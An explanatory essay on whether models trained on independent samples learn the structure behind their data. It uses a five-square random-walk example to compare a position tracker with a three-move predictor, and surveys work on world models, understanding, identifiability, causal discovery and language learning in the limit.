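# Whether a model trained on independent samples understands the structure behind its data

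## What does it mean to learn from independent samples?

In machine learning, a computer learns to predict from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote down. A developer gathers a large collection of examples, such as sentences, recorded games, or measured positions of planets, and a training program adjusts a model until it predicts them well. A grammar and a writer's purpose produced the sentences, the rules of a game produced the recorded games, and the law of gravitation produced the planets' positions, but the collection contains only the results. Researchers disagree about whether a model that predicts these results well has also learned what produced them. Stating the disagreement precisely requires a few terms from statistics.

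### Samples, training and held-out error

A probability distribution gives every possible example a probability. Samples are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., when they all come from the same distribution and no draw influences another, as with repeated rolls of one die. The words in a letter depend heavily on each other, while letters by strangers are almost independent, so theorists often treat a whole sequence, such as a letter, as one sample. In *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026), for example, the learner receives independent sequences, and each element depends on a limited number of earlier elements in its sequence. Real text is only roughly i.i.d., since web pages copy one another and language changes.

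The usual training task is next-step prediction. Given the start of a sequence, the model computes a probability for each element that might come next. In a language model, the elements are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training program compares these probabilities with the element that did come next. A common penalty is the log loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to that element. The penalty is one bit when p is 1/2 and zero when p is 1. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the average penalty.

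The i.i.d. picture applies to the first stage of training a large language model, when it learns to make predictions from a very large body of data. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from this simpler process. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants.

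A low training loss proves little by itself, because a sufficiently flexible model can fit anything, even random labels. The quantity of interest is the expected loss on a fresh sample, R(f) = E[ℓ(f, z)], where f is the model, z the sample and ℓ the loss. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calls this the generalisation error and notes that nobody can compute it exactly without knowing the distribution, which nobody does. Developers can estimate it by setting some samples aside before training and averaging the model's loss over them afterwards. Because the model doesn't depend on those samples, this only requires estimating a mean. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls splitting the data this way the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

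Frontier developers still evaluate models on held-out data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the scores of 13 OpenAI models on one fixed held-out dataset, which the company took from its own code. The loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This loss measures prediction on only one distribution. *Dive into Deep Learning* stresses that if the distribution shifts between training and use, we can't conclude anything about the model's error without a further assumption.

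### Memorisation, generalisation and surface statistics

Held-out error exposes one kind of failure, which is memorising the training examples without learning the patterns in them. The same textbook chapter imagines two students who prepare from old exam papers. Ellie memorises every answer, while Irene has a poor memory but picks up patterns and gets 90% right. Ellie scores higher if the exam reuses old questions. If the questions are new, she may freeze, while Irene might still get 90%.

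Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this contrast in *How much do language models memorize?*. They define unintended memorisation as the information a model contains about its particular dataset, and generalisation as the information it contains about the process that generated the data. To isolate memorisation, they trained models on random bit strings, where there is nothing general to learn, and found that GPT-style models store roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, the models memorised until they had filled that capacity, after which memorisation fell and generalisation began.

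To decide what counts as general, Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model, which for text is a larger network of the same family trained on far more data. Whatever helps the larger network predict text counts as general, whether or not it has anything to do with how people write. The measurement therefore captures something weaker than knowledge of how the data came about, which is what "information about the process that generated the data" suggests.

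The generating structure of a dataset is the set of states, rules or causes that produce it, whereas the distribution is only the resulting pattern of probabilities. Surface statistics are regularities that help prediction without representing the structure. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) asks whether language models just memorise surface statistics or rely on internal representations of the process behind the sequences. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* illustrates the question with a parable. A crow outside a window hears two people call out their moves in Othello, a board game. After many games the crow starts to call out moves too, and they are almost always legal. A listener cannot tell from the calls alone whether the crow keeps track of the board or strings together common patterns.

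The word "memorise" blurs the difference between storing training examples and learning surface statistics. Surface statistics generalise. For example, *u* usually follows *q* in new English text, as it does in the training text. A model that learned only such regularities would do well on the held-out test that Ellie fails, so a good held-out score doesn't show whether a model understands the structure behind its data.

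### A walker on five squares

A toy case shows how much the two can differ. It simplifies a case from the experiments in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) illustrates that case with a frog that calls out each jump along a row of lily pads.

Five squares lie in a row, numbered 1 to 5. A walker starts on square 1. On squares 2, 3 and 4 it steps left or right with equal probability; on square 1 it must step right, and on square 5 it must step left. It records each move as L or R, but not the square it is on. One sample is one whole walk of, say, 100 moves, and separate walks are i.i.d. About 5 × 10²³ different walks of that length are possible, so a stored collection of old walks is almost useless for predicting a new one.

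The hidden structure is the walker's position, which starts at 1, goes up by one for every R and goes down by one for every L. A model that keeps this count, the position tracker, can predict every move with exactly the right probabilities. Over a long walk, the walker spends an eighth of its time on each end square and a quarter on each of the other three. The tracker's loss is zero at the ends, where the next move is certain, and one bit on the other squares. This averages to 0.75 bits per move, the lowest average loss any predictor can achieve.

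The rival takes only the last three moves as input. For each of the eight possible triples, it outputs the long-run frequency with which R comes next. Take the triple RRR. The walker can have made those moves in two ways:

- It started on square 1 and is now on square 4. The probability is 1/8 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/32.
- It started on square 2 and is now on square 5. The probability is 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/32.

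The two are equally likely. On square 4 an R follows half the time; on square 5 it never does. The three-move model cannot separate them, so its best forecast for R is 1/4, which is wrong on both squares and right on average. The same calculation for the other triples that end in R gives these figures (those that end in L are mirror images):

| Last three moves | Share of a long walk | Where the walker may be | Chance of R next |
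|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 1/16 | 4 or 5 (1/2 each) | 1/4 |
| RLR | 3/16 | 2 or 5 (1/3 each), 3 or 4 (1/6 each) | 1/3 |
| LRR | 1/8 | 3 (1/2), 4 or 5 (1/4 each) | 3/8 |
| LLR | 1/8 | 2 (1/2), 3 or 4 (1/4 each) | 1/2 |

By one common measure, the three-move model does as well without the position. When each model has to name the likeliest next move, both are right 62.5% of the time. At an end square the three-move model's best guess always happens to be the forced move, and in the middle no guess beats a coin flip. Its best guess is also always legal, so a model can score perfectly on legality with no record of the position. Vafa and colleagues report the same perfect score for every network they trained on their five-square version, in which the walker may also stay put.

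Log loss does distinguish the two. The three-move model averages 0.93 bits per move, against 0.75 for the tracker and 1 for a coin flip. It assigns about 8% of its probability to moves that the walker cannot make. When it generates its own walk, it will eventually produce five Rs in a row, which is impossible on five squares. But someone who saw only the 0.93 and didn't know that 0.75 was attainable would see a model that beats chance on fresh data, and might well not investigate further.

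Tracking the walker's position helps even less on larger structures. On a row of 101 squares, the walker is at an end only one move in a hundred, so perfect tracking lowers the loss from a coin flip's 1 bit per move to only 0.99.

### How general is the problem?

The toy example illustrates a general theorem. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves that if the past of a process carries at most I bits of information about its future, the best predictor limited to the last ℓ observations has an average excess loss of at most I/ℓ over the best predictor with the whole past. For a process with n hidden states, I is at most log₂ n. The toy has five squares, so I is at most 2.32 bits, and the excess loss with a three-move window is at most 0.77 bits per move. The actual figure is 0.18. Roughly, the theorem holds because whenever a short-memory predictor does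 badly, the observation it failed to predict carries information about the forgotten past, and that observation is now in the window. The past carries only I bits of information about the future, which limits how often this can happen.

Sharan and colleagues consider their result welcome for a task such as financial forecasting, because a simple method is enough. For language they call it a kind of negative result, because a model with no access to long-range structure can still have a low average error, which makes average error a poor measure where that structure matters. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives an everyday example, a passage that opens with a visit to a bar. A predictor that uses only the last few words can't take the bar into account, and may continue with a three-course menu. One remedy Sharan and colleagues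 suggest is to score models only at chosen steps. In the walk, these could be the steps where the walker has reached square 5 by way of RRR. The tracker's loss at those steps is zero, while the three-move model always gives an impossible move a probability of 1/4.

None of this shows that next-step training cannot produce a position tracker. Tracking position would lower the loss by 0.18 bits, so training that keeps reducing the loss favours it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives some support for this possibility. It proves that minimising next-token loss in recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from step to step, yields a model whose output closely matches the training distribution over long stretches. No test of limited complexity that examines k consecutive tokens can distinguish the model's text from real text, and the required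 network size grows only polynomially with k. The theorem covers what a well-optimised model produces but not how the model produces it, and it does not apply to a model whose training stopped at 0.93 bits.

Forecasting the next step also doesn't always require knowing the exact position. Squares 2, 3 and 4 have the same next-step forecast, half L and half R, but differ in what can happen two or three moves later. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses a two-dimensional grid with the same feature, where position and time together determine the probabilities of the entire future, but the next step alone depends on less. A model could store the full position, or only as much of it as the next forecast requires at each moment.

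### Procedure and model

The two predictors compared so far are trained models, meaning fixed rules that turn a record of moves into a forecast. A learning procedure is the method that produces such a rule from samples. For example, counting how often R follows each triple is a learning procedure, and the table of eight frequencies it returns for the five-square row is a trained model. The same procedure returns a different table when it is given walks from a row of seven squares. Another procedure might estimate the length of the row from the samples and return a tracker for a row of that length.

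A large neural network can be treated as a learning procedure or as a fixed predictor. Vafa and colleagues treat a foundation model, a network that developers adapt to many tasks, as a learning procedure, because it returns a new predictor whenever someone supplies a small new dataset. Other researchers take one fixed network and examine its outputs. It matters which of the two a claim is about. A tracker built for five squares is a fixed predictor that is perfect on five squares and fails on seven. A guarantee of doing well on every row, which minimax risk makes exact, can only apply to a procedure.

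Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the economists behind the lattice experiments, told MIT that "we know how to test whether an algorithm predicts well" but have no such test for understanding, and that even defining understanding was a challenge. In the walker example, understanding the row could mean making exact forecasts, keeping an internal count of the position, or being able to answer new questions about the squares. It is unclear whether any number of recorded walks could give a model that understanding if some other hidden arrangement would have produced the same records. It is also unclear how anyone could check for it, since a model that keeps no count makes best guesses that are just as good.

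## What would count as understanding?

Whether the position tracker or the three-move model understands the row of squares depends on what understanding requires. Some writers think it requires a link between symbols and the world, which no amount of recorded data could supply. Others think it requires only an internal model that captures some of the data's regularities, which even the three-move model has to a degree. Most of the debate has been about language, where sceptics start from the difference between words and what people mean by them.

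### The octopus argument

The best-known sceptical case is Bender and Koller (2020), *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form, and they define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. Language-model training supplies only the expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that, however many there are, they don't contain enough information for a model to learn the pairs.

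"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates its argument with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually predicts B's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well because it only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to write after similar messages. A may accept this, but only because A reads a meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, who begs for a way to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

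The story supports two claims. The first is that the octopus's words have no connection to coconuts. This follows from the definition of meaning, so nothing the octopus does could refute it. The second is a prediction about behaviour, that the octopus's replies will eventually give it away. Bender and Koller predict this because people keep having new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This assumes that a learner without access to meaning can only store replies. The three-move model stores no walks, yet it gives sensible forecasts for walks that nobody has recorded.

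By late 2026 AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so sceptics can't base their case on weak performance. But these proofs don't show that a model can gain understanding from i.i.d. samples alone, because developers train such systems on more than that. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model also receives feedback on whether its attempts at a problem succeeded. Bender and Koller limit their claim to systems trained only to predict strings, and they accept that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from data that also specify how the meanings of different pieces of text are related.

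*Meaning* is ambiguous here. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates linguistic meaning, which an expression keeps in every context, from speaker meaning, which is what someone intends by it on one occasion. Bender and Koller think neither can be learned from form. The walker intends nothing by its moves, so they have only a counterpart of linguistic meaning, which is that R stands for one square to the right.

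### How much meaning can a learner get from text?

Bender and Koller also give a version of the argument without speakers, in which a developer trains a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any record of program outputs, and then asks it to run a program. They think the request is absurd because the training data contain nothing about how to execute code. Critics pointed out that real code includes unit tests, which check that a program does what its author expects. A line such as `assert x == 3` after `x = 3` is some evidence of what the equals sign does. Bender and Koller replied that a learner able to use such lines already has partial access to meaning, because its developers must have equipped it to interpret them.

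*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this exchange. Its learner has an advantage over any model that only receives samples, because it can submit any two expressions and any context and always receive a true answer about whether the two have the same value there. The learner succeeds if it can represent each expression so that a second program, given any two of these representations and any context, can tell whether the expressions have the same value in that context.

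For some languages, a learner can give expressions with the same value the same representation. In plain arithmetic, an expression such as 2+6 has the same value wherever it validly appears. The learner lists all possible strings in a fixed order, queries whether each in turn equals 2+6, and uses the position of the first match as the representation. The expression 4+4 has the same first match, so it gets the same representation. The search always ends because the list eventually reaches the expression itself.

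The method fails when an expression's value can change with the context, as a variable's can. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small languages, one for each value of a hidden number m, which may be any whole number or infinity. Every program contains a visible number n and a function, `leq()`, that checks whether n is less than m. The learner has to work out when `leq()` has the same value as `True`. If m is infinite, the answer to every question about the two expressions is "same". The learner must stop asking at some point. Suppose the largest n it has tried is 1,000. It would have received the same answers if m were 1,001, but `leq()` would then return `False` at n = 1,001. The learner builds the same representations in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

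Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold. Their standard is also strict, since one mistake anywhere counts as failure. If n is at most a million, the learner can find where the answers change in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range.

Another problem with reading the theorem as support for the octopus argument is that someone who ran these programs and watched the output would be just as stuck, because each run would show only whether one particular n is below m. Even a learner with eyes and hands would have to choose among infinitely many possibilities using finite evidence.

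### Does a good predictor need a model of the world?

In *LLMs show that perception doesn't reveal reality* (December 2026), a more recent sceptic, the computational psychologist Barenholtz, argues against the idea that perception consults an inner model of reality. According to the article's summary, a language model "stores no facts, no model of the world" and simply writes one word at a time, feeding each back in to produce the next. Barenholtz's main argument is that a brain exists to produce useful behaviour, and if its input carries enough information to reconstruct the world, it could use that information to act directly, without building a model first. Barenholtz acknowledges that researchers have read the state of an Othello board out of a network's internal activity, but disputes the conclusion that such systems must be building world models, as brains supposedly do.

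The walker example suggests a limit to this argument. The full record of moves determines the position, so a predictor could forecast from the record without containing anything that looks like a map. But to reach the optimal 0.75 bits, it must give R a probability of zero after every record that ends on square 5, one after every record that ends on square 1, and a half after all the others. Before it can make these forecasts, it has to sort the records by the walker's position, at least into "left end", "right end" and "middle". That sorting goes beyond surface statistics, even if one declines to call it a model of the row.

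Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make the corresponding case for language. A text may refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or in another language, and related text tends to follow in each case. A model that connects these references to one internal variable will predict better than a model that treats each phrase separately, so training favours the connection. They cite Anthropic researchers who found such a variable in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

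Beckmann and Queloz also give the sceptic's best answer. Any efficient compression of a complicated process will contain variables that correlate with that process's variables, so a correlation doesn't show that anything inside the model *represents* the bridge. They therefore require that the model use the variable to produce its output. The Anthropic researchers checked this by fixing the bridge variable at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude then answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, whereas it normally answered that it had none.

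The use requirement answers the objection that a model has only learned correlations, but it doesn't supply what Bender and Koller ask for, since the model still only links text and pictures to more text. Potts, Icard and colleagues took neither side of the dispute in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They thought it far from obvious that foundation models could ever achieve understanding, but knew of no definitive reason why they could not.

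The argument from prediction is also incomplete, because it shows only that structure helps prediction. On the row of 101 squares it hardly helps, and when the gain is that small, training may never find the structure.

### Understanding by degrees

If training can stop partway, a yes-or-no verdict may be the wrong thing to ask for. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers a graded definition. Understanding, on this account, always concerns a particular property of a particular target system, and it has four conditions:

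1. The agent contains a model that is adequate for the purpose at hand.
2. That model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable "bridge principles" connect parts of the model to parts of the target. In the walker's case, one of these is the convention that R stands for a step to the right.
4. The agent can use the model to derive claims about the property that are at least approximately correct.

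Freeborn makes the second condition precise with description lengths. Let L(D) be the number of bits needed to list the data outright, L(H) the number needed to state a hypothesis H, and L(D | H) the number needed to fill in the data once H is known. The hypothesis compresses the data if L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D). Listing 1,000 walks of 100 moves each takes 100,000 bits. Both the three-move model and the tracker compress this data without memorising anything. The three-move model takes about 93,000 bits, plus a little for the eight frequencies, and the tracker takes about 75,000, plus a little for the counting rule.

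Compression is therefore necessary but not enough, and Freeborn adds a test of robustness. The tester changes something that should make no difference to the property and checks that the prediction stays roughly the same. For example, the records RRRR and RRRRLR both leave the walker on square 5, where it can only step left. The tracker gives R a probability of zero in both cases. The three-move model uses only the last three moves, RRR in one case and RLR in the other, so its probability for R changes from 1/4 to 1/3 although nothing relevant has changed.

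Freeborn thinks trained networks often meet the four conditions. The clearest example is a small network that learned addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 110 + 5 gives 2. Freeborn trained it on 60% of all possible pairs. It soon answered those pairs almost perfectly but did badly on the pairs Freeborn had held back. Much later in training, its accuracy on the held-back pairs rose sharply to nearly perfect.

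Beckmann and Queloz explain the method that Nanda and colleagues found in a similar network. The network treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the final angle gives the remainder. With one circle, neighbouring numbers score almost as well as the right one, so the network combines five circles that turn at different speeds.

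This outcome depended on weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that favours simpler solutions, and on addition modulo 113 having a simple rule to find. Without such conditions, Freeborn expects networks to learn a patchwork of pieces that are each reliable only in some cases. Training reaches patchworks easily, and once one has lowered the loss, there is little pressure to replace it with something more unified. Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that networks learn real regularities but rarely organise them into a few principles that apply everywhere.

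The three-move model is a patchwork in this sense, because seeing what follows RRR changes only one of its eight frequencies. By contrast, when a tracker learns where the row ends, that can change its forecast after any record that reaches that square. Freeborn leaves language models for later work. Whether they understand language and whether that gives them any understanding of the world would have to be treated as separate questions.

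Beckmann and Queloz do discuss language models, and they distinguish kinds of understanding by what a model has connected:

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing, as the bridge variable does. A walker model would have it if one internal variable responded to every record that ends on square 5, whatever the route.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects things to facts about them, and in its dynamic form it keeps up as the facts change. For the walker, this means updating the position with every move.
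- Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule, as the circles do for addition. The walker's rule is to add one for R and subtract one for L.

The tracker has all three, while the three-move model has none. The three-move model is a table of how often each continuation follows a short sequence, which is what language models are in the deflationary picture Beckmann and Queloz describe.

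Beckmann and Queloz describe real language models as using a "motley mix" of mechanisms in parallel, some principled and some crude, and don't conclude that these models resemble the tracker. To add 36 and 59, for instance, the language model Claude 3.5 combines one mechanism that estimates the sum as about 92 with others that work out its final digits. A single network might therefore track the position on some walks and rely on recent moves on others. Beckmann and Queloz infer that we can't tell, even from broad success at a task, which kind of mechanism produced it.

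### When tracking every state is not enough

All these accounts treat a good internal model as the goal. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that a world model can fall short of understanding. They define a world model as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They don't deny that AI systems could understand things.

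One case, from Douglas Hofstadter, is an imaginary computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Each domino pops back up some time after it falls, so signals can travel around the network repeatedly. Someone sets up 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. If the machine finds a divisor, a signal runs down one stretch of dominoes, and if it finds none, a signal runs down another. The dominoes on the divisor stretch never fall. With a perfect world model, which tracks every domino at every moment, the explanation is that none of their neighbours fell, and that none of the neighbours' neighbours did either. The fact that 641 is prime explains the whole pattern, but that fact isn't the state of any domino.

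Similarly, we can ask why the walker is never on square 4 after 100 moves. The tracker will never record it there, however many walks it counts through. The walker starts on square 1, and every move takes it from an odd square to an even one or back, so after an even number of moves it must be on an odd square. The tracker's count is consistent with this fact at every step, but the tracker contains no statement of it.

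Gupta and Pruthi consider the reply that a richer world model might include "641 is prime" among its states. They answer that if any abstract fact can count as a state, the claim that a system has a world model explains less and becomes harder to refute. That seems right as an objection to using the term loosely, but the domino case establishes something narrower, that *explaining* a system takes more than simulating it. Their case from mathematics is similar. Following Henri Poincaré, they distinguish checking that every step of a proof is valid from seeing why the steps come in that order. A system could pass every test of prediction without being able to explain anything, so a tester who cares about explanation has to test for it separately.

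### Four criteria

Apart from explanation, these accounts mostly require four things that a researcher can check in a trained model. The two models of the walker show how the checks differ.

| Criterion | Check | Position tracker | Three-move model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | Average log loss on new walks, where 0.75 bits is the best possible | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Respect for states | Records that end on the same square get the same forecast | Always | No: R gets 1/4 after RRRR and 1/3 after RRRRLR |
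| Transfer to new tasks | Use the model to name the walker's current square | Always right | Right at most 44% of the time |
| Internal representation | Find the position inside the model, change it and see whether the forecast follows | Changing the count from 3 to 5 rules out R | Contains no position to change |

The accounts differ on which of these checks matter most. Merrill and colleagues' definition is closest to respect for states, since it requires a representation to treat two things as equal exactly when they are equal. The tracker meets this requirement, but the three-move model doesn't. Freeborn would credit both models with some understanding of the row, and the tracker with much more. Beckmann and Queloz put most weight on internal representation and would credit only the tracker. For Gupta and Pruthi, the tracker has a complete world model but may still not understand why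 the walker avoids square 4. Barenholtz's argument gives no reason to value the tracker's count beyond the forecasts it produces.

Neither model understands anything by Bender and Koller's standard, because nothing in the training data connects R to an actual step. Freeborn's third condition also requires a connection, but fixed conventions chosen by engineers can supply it, provided that those conventions are part of the system in normal use. Bender and Koller would presumably credit that connection to the engineers. This disagreement is about where to draw the line between the system that understands and its users, so more data about the walker won't resolve it.

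Partial success on any of the checks is easy to overrate. The 44% in the table comes from guessing the most likely square after each triple of moves. Someone who knew nothing about the moves would be right only 25% of the time. A probe can therefore read the walker's position at well above chance even if the model keeps no count.

Transfer results depend heavily on the choice of task. Suppose a tester runs both models, unchanged, on a row of seven squares. The tracker, which tracks the five-square row perfectly, gives a step to the right from square 5 a probability of zero. On the longer row, the walker takes that step half the time it is on square 5, so the tracker's log loss is infinite. The three-move model, which doesn't track the row at all, gives every move a probability of at least 1/4 and averages 0.98 bits, slightly better than a coin flip.

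## Can samples alone single out the structure that produced them?

The walker's records could also have come from a ring of eight squares instead of the five-square row. Suppose the walker steps clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability, recording R when a step takes it further from its starting square and L when a step brings it closer. It always records R on the starting square, where both steps lead away, and L on the opposite square, four steps away, where both lead back. Everywhere else, R and L are equally likely. Distance from the start therefore follows the same rules as position on the row, so every record has the same probability on the ring as on the row.

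After the record RRRRLLLL, the walker is back where it started. On the row, it has retraced its steps, but on the ring there is an even chance that it has gone all the way round, and no number of records can show which happened.

### Identifiability

Statisticians call a structure identifiable if no other structure in the class produces the same distribution of samples. When two structures share a distribution, more data doesn't help tell them apart, because a learning procedure uses only the samples. Its success rates on the two structures can't add up to more than 100%. For example, if a row and a ring produce the same distribution, a procedure that answers "row" 70% of the time when the truth is the row also answers "row" 70% of the time when the truth is the ring, so it correctly identifies the ring at most 30% of the time.

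Whether samples can identify a structure depends on which other structures are being considered and on what each sample contains. Considering only rows rules out the ring. But if each sample is a walk of 100 moves, all rows of 101 squares or more still produce the same records, because the walk is too short to reach the far end and turn back.

Identifiability also assumes unlimited data. A row of 60 squares and an endless row produce different distributions, but on the endless row only about one in 700 million 100-move walks goes past square 60. A sample of a million walks would almost certainly contain nothing that distinguishes the two rows.

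### Which variable is the cause?

The same problem arises with cause and effect. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe causal discovery as the question of whether the joint distribution of some variables determines their causal structure. The joint distribution of two variables often does not determine it.

Take two variables, X and Y, that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree in 90% of samples. Perhaps X is a coin flip and Y copies it with a 10% error rate. Then both are 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Perhaps Y is the coin flip and X copies it, which gives 0.45 again, and the other three combinations match too. Or perhaps both copy a hidden third variable, each with an error rate of about 5.3%. The three accounts differ only in what happens when someone sets a variable by hand:

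| | X causes Y | Y causes X | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y agree in recorded samples | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Y is 1 after someone sets X to 1 | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| X is 1 after someone sets Y to 1 | 50% | 90% | 50% |

A model trained on the recorded samples can predict Y from X, or X from Y, with 90% accuracy, whichever account is true. The samples give it no basis for choosing between the columns in the last two rows. A hundred trials in which someone sets X to 1 would help distinguish the first case from the others, since Y would be 1 about 90 times in the first case and about 50 times in the others. But those trials are an experiment, and their results come from a different distribution than the recorded samples.

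Without an experiment, we can still narrow the class of possible structures by making assumptions. Suppose X is 1 in 80% of samples and Y copies it with a 10% error rate, whatever the value of X. If Y caused X instead, X would have to miscopy Y about 3% of the time when Y is 1 and about 31% of the time when Y is 0 to produce the same data. So if we assume that one variable copies the other and that the error rate is the same for both values, only "X causes Y" fits. These assumptions don't come from the samples, so the conclusion is justified only if we have other reasons to believe them.

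### Identifying a language from examples

If the class of possible structures is infinite, a learner may be unable to settle on the right one even when no two of them produce the same distribution. Mark Gold proved this in 1967 for languages, defined in this theory as sets of strings.

In Gold's model, the learner has a list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. An adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and presents its strings one at a time. The adversary may choose any order and repeat strings, but every string in K must eventually appear. After each string, the learner guesses a language from the list. It never sees an invalid string, and nobody tells it whether its guesses are right. The learner identifies K in the limit if every guess from some point on is K.

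The rows show how this can succeed or fail. A row's language is the set of all records, of any length, that a walker can produce there. The five-square row's language contains RRRR but not RRRRR, and a longer row's language contains every record in a shorter row's language. If the list contains every finite row with at least two squares, the learner can always guess the shortest row that fits the records so far. Eventually a record will reach the far end of the true row, and the guess will be right from then on.

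If the possibilities also include a row that never ends, the adversary can make any learner fail. It presents records from the two-square row until the learner guesses "two", which the learner must eventually do, or it would fail when the truth is two squares. The adversary then presents records from the three-square row until the learner guesses "three", and so on. It starts each stage with the shortest record that fits on the current row and hasn't yet appeared. Every record possible on the endless row therefore appears eventually, so the true language is that of the endless row. The learner fails because it has guessed a finite row infinitely often.

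*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) presents Gold's version using a chain of ever larger finite languages and the language that contains them all. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists of languages avoid the problem. Every language L on the list must contain a finite set of strings, called a tell-tale, that is not contained in any proper subset of L on the list. There must also be a procedure that lists the tell-tales. For the five-square row, the single record RRRR is a tell-tale, because no shorter row allows it. The endless row has none, since any finite set of records fits on some finite row.

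The condition guards against overgeneralising. A learner that guesses too small a language will eventually see a string that doesn't fit, but one that guesses too large a language never will, because the larger language also contains every string it sees. Most lists of interest fail the condition, including the list of all regular languages (those a machine with finitely many states can recognise).

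### Why generating is easier than identifying

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, keep Gold's model but change the task. At each step the learner must produce a string instead of naming K, and it succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to K and hasn't yet appeared. They prove that this is possible for every countable list of infinite languages, including those on which identification fails.

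In the row example, the learner can produce valid new records without identifying the true row. It finds the furthest square that any record has reached and produces a new record that stays within it. Every row that fits the data allows such a record, so the output is valid from the start, even when the true row is endless.

In other cases, the learner can't be certain that any unseen string belongs to K. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, K is an arithmetic progression, such as 10, 13, 16 and so on, mixed with finitely many stray numbers. The numbers seen so far could all be strays. The learner can still guess by taking the two largest numbers it has seen and adding their difference to the larger. It may be wrong for a long time, but eventually the two largest numbers will both exceed every stray. Both will then come from the progression, and so will the next guess.

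The general proof has to deal with languages that are too large. Suppose the learner generates from the first language on the list that fits the data. If a language that contains K comes before K on the list, no string will ever contradict it, and the learner may produce invalid strings forever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this as follows:

1. At step t, the learner considers the first t languages and discards those that lack any of the strings seen so far.
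2. It calls a remaining language critical if it is a subset of every remaining language that comes before it. The critical languages are therefore nested, each inside the ones before.
3. It produces an unseen string from the last critical language.

Each language that comes before K either contains all of K or lacks some string of K. If it lacks one, that string eventually appears and the learner discards the language. K therefore becomes critical after finitely many steps and stays critical. The last critical language is then either K or a subset of K, so any string from it is valid. The learner doesn't detect when this point has come or identify which of the critical languages is K.

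There is generally no fixed number of examples after which the output is sure to be valid. *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026), which formalises the central results of this theory in the proof-checking language Lean, distinguishes guarantees by what this threshold may depend on. In generation in the limit, it may depend on both the language and the order in which its strings appear. Stronger guarantees require a threshold that depends only on the language, or a single number of distinct examples that works for every language in the class.

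Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, for any finite list of candidate structures, a fixed number of records is enough to start generating valid new ones, even when no fixed number is enough to identify the right structure. Suppose the only candidates are a row of five squares and a row of six. The adversary can hold back records that reach square 6 for as long as it likes, so no fixed number of records settles which row it is. But any unseen record that fits on five squares is valid on both rows, so a model can generate valid records from the start.

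These results weaken the case for inferring that a model knows a structure because its output is valid. A program that only produces RL, RLRL, RLRLRL and so on never makes an invalid move on any row, yet it contains no information about the row's length.

### What changes when the samples are random

Kalavasis and colleagues show that i.i.d. samples don't make a list of languages identifiable if it isn't identifiable in Gold's model, even though the samples don't come from an adversary who withholds the telling examples. In their version, the examples come from a fixed but unknown distribution that gives positive probability to every string in K and zero to all others. If a list is not identifiable in Gold's model, then for every learning procedure there is such a distribution on which its probability of naming the wrong language doesn't shrink to zero as the number of samples grows.

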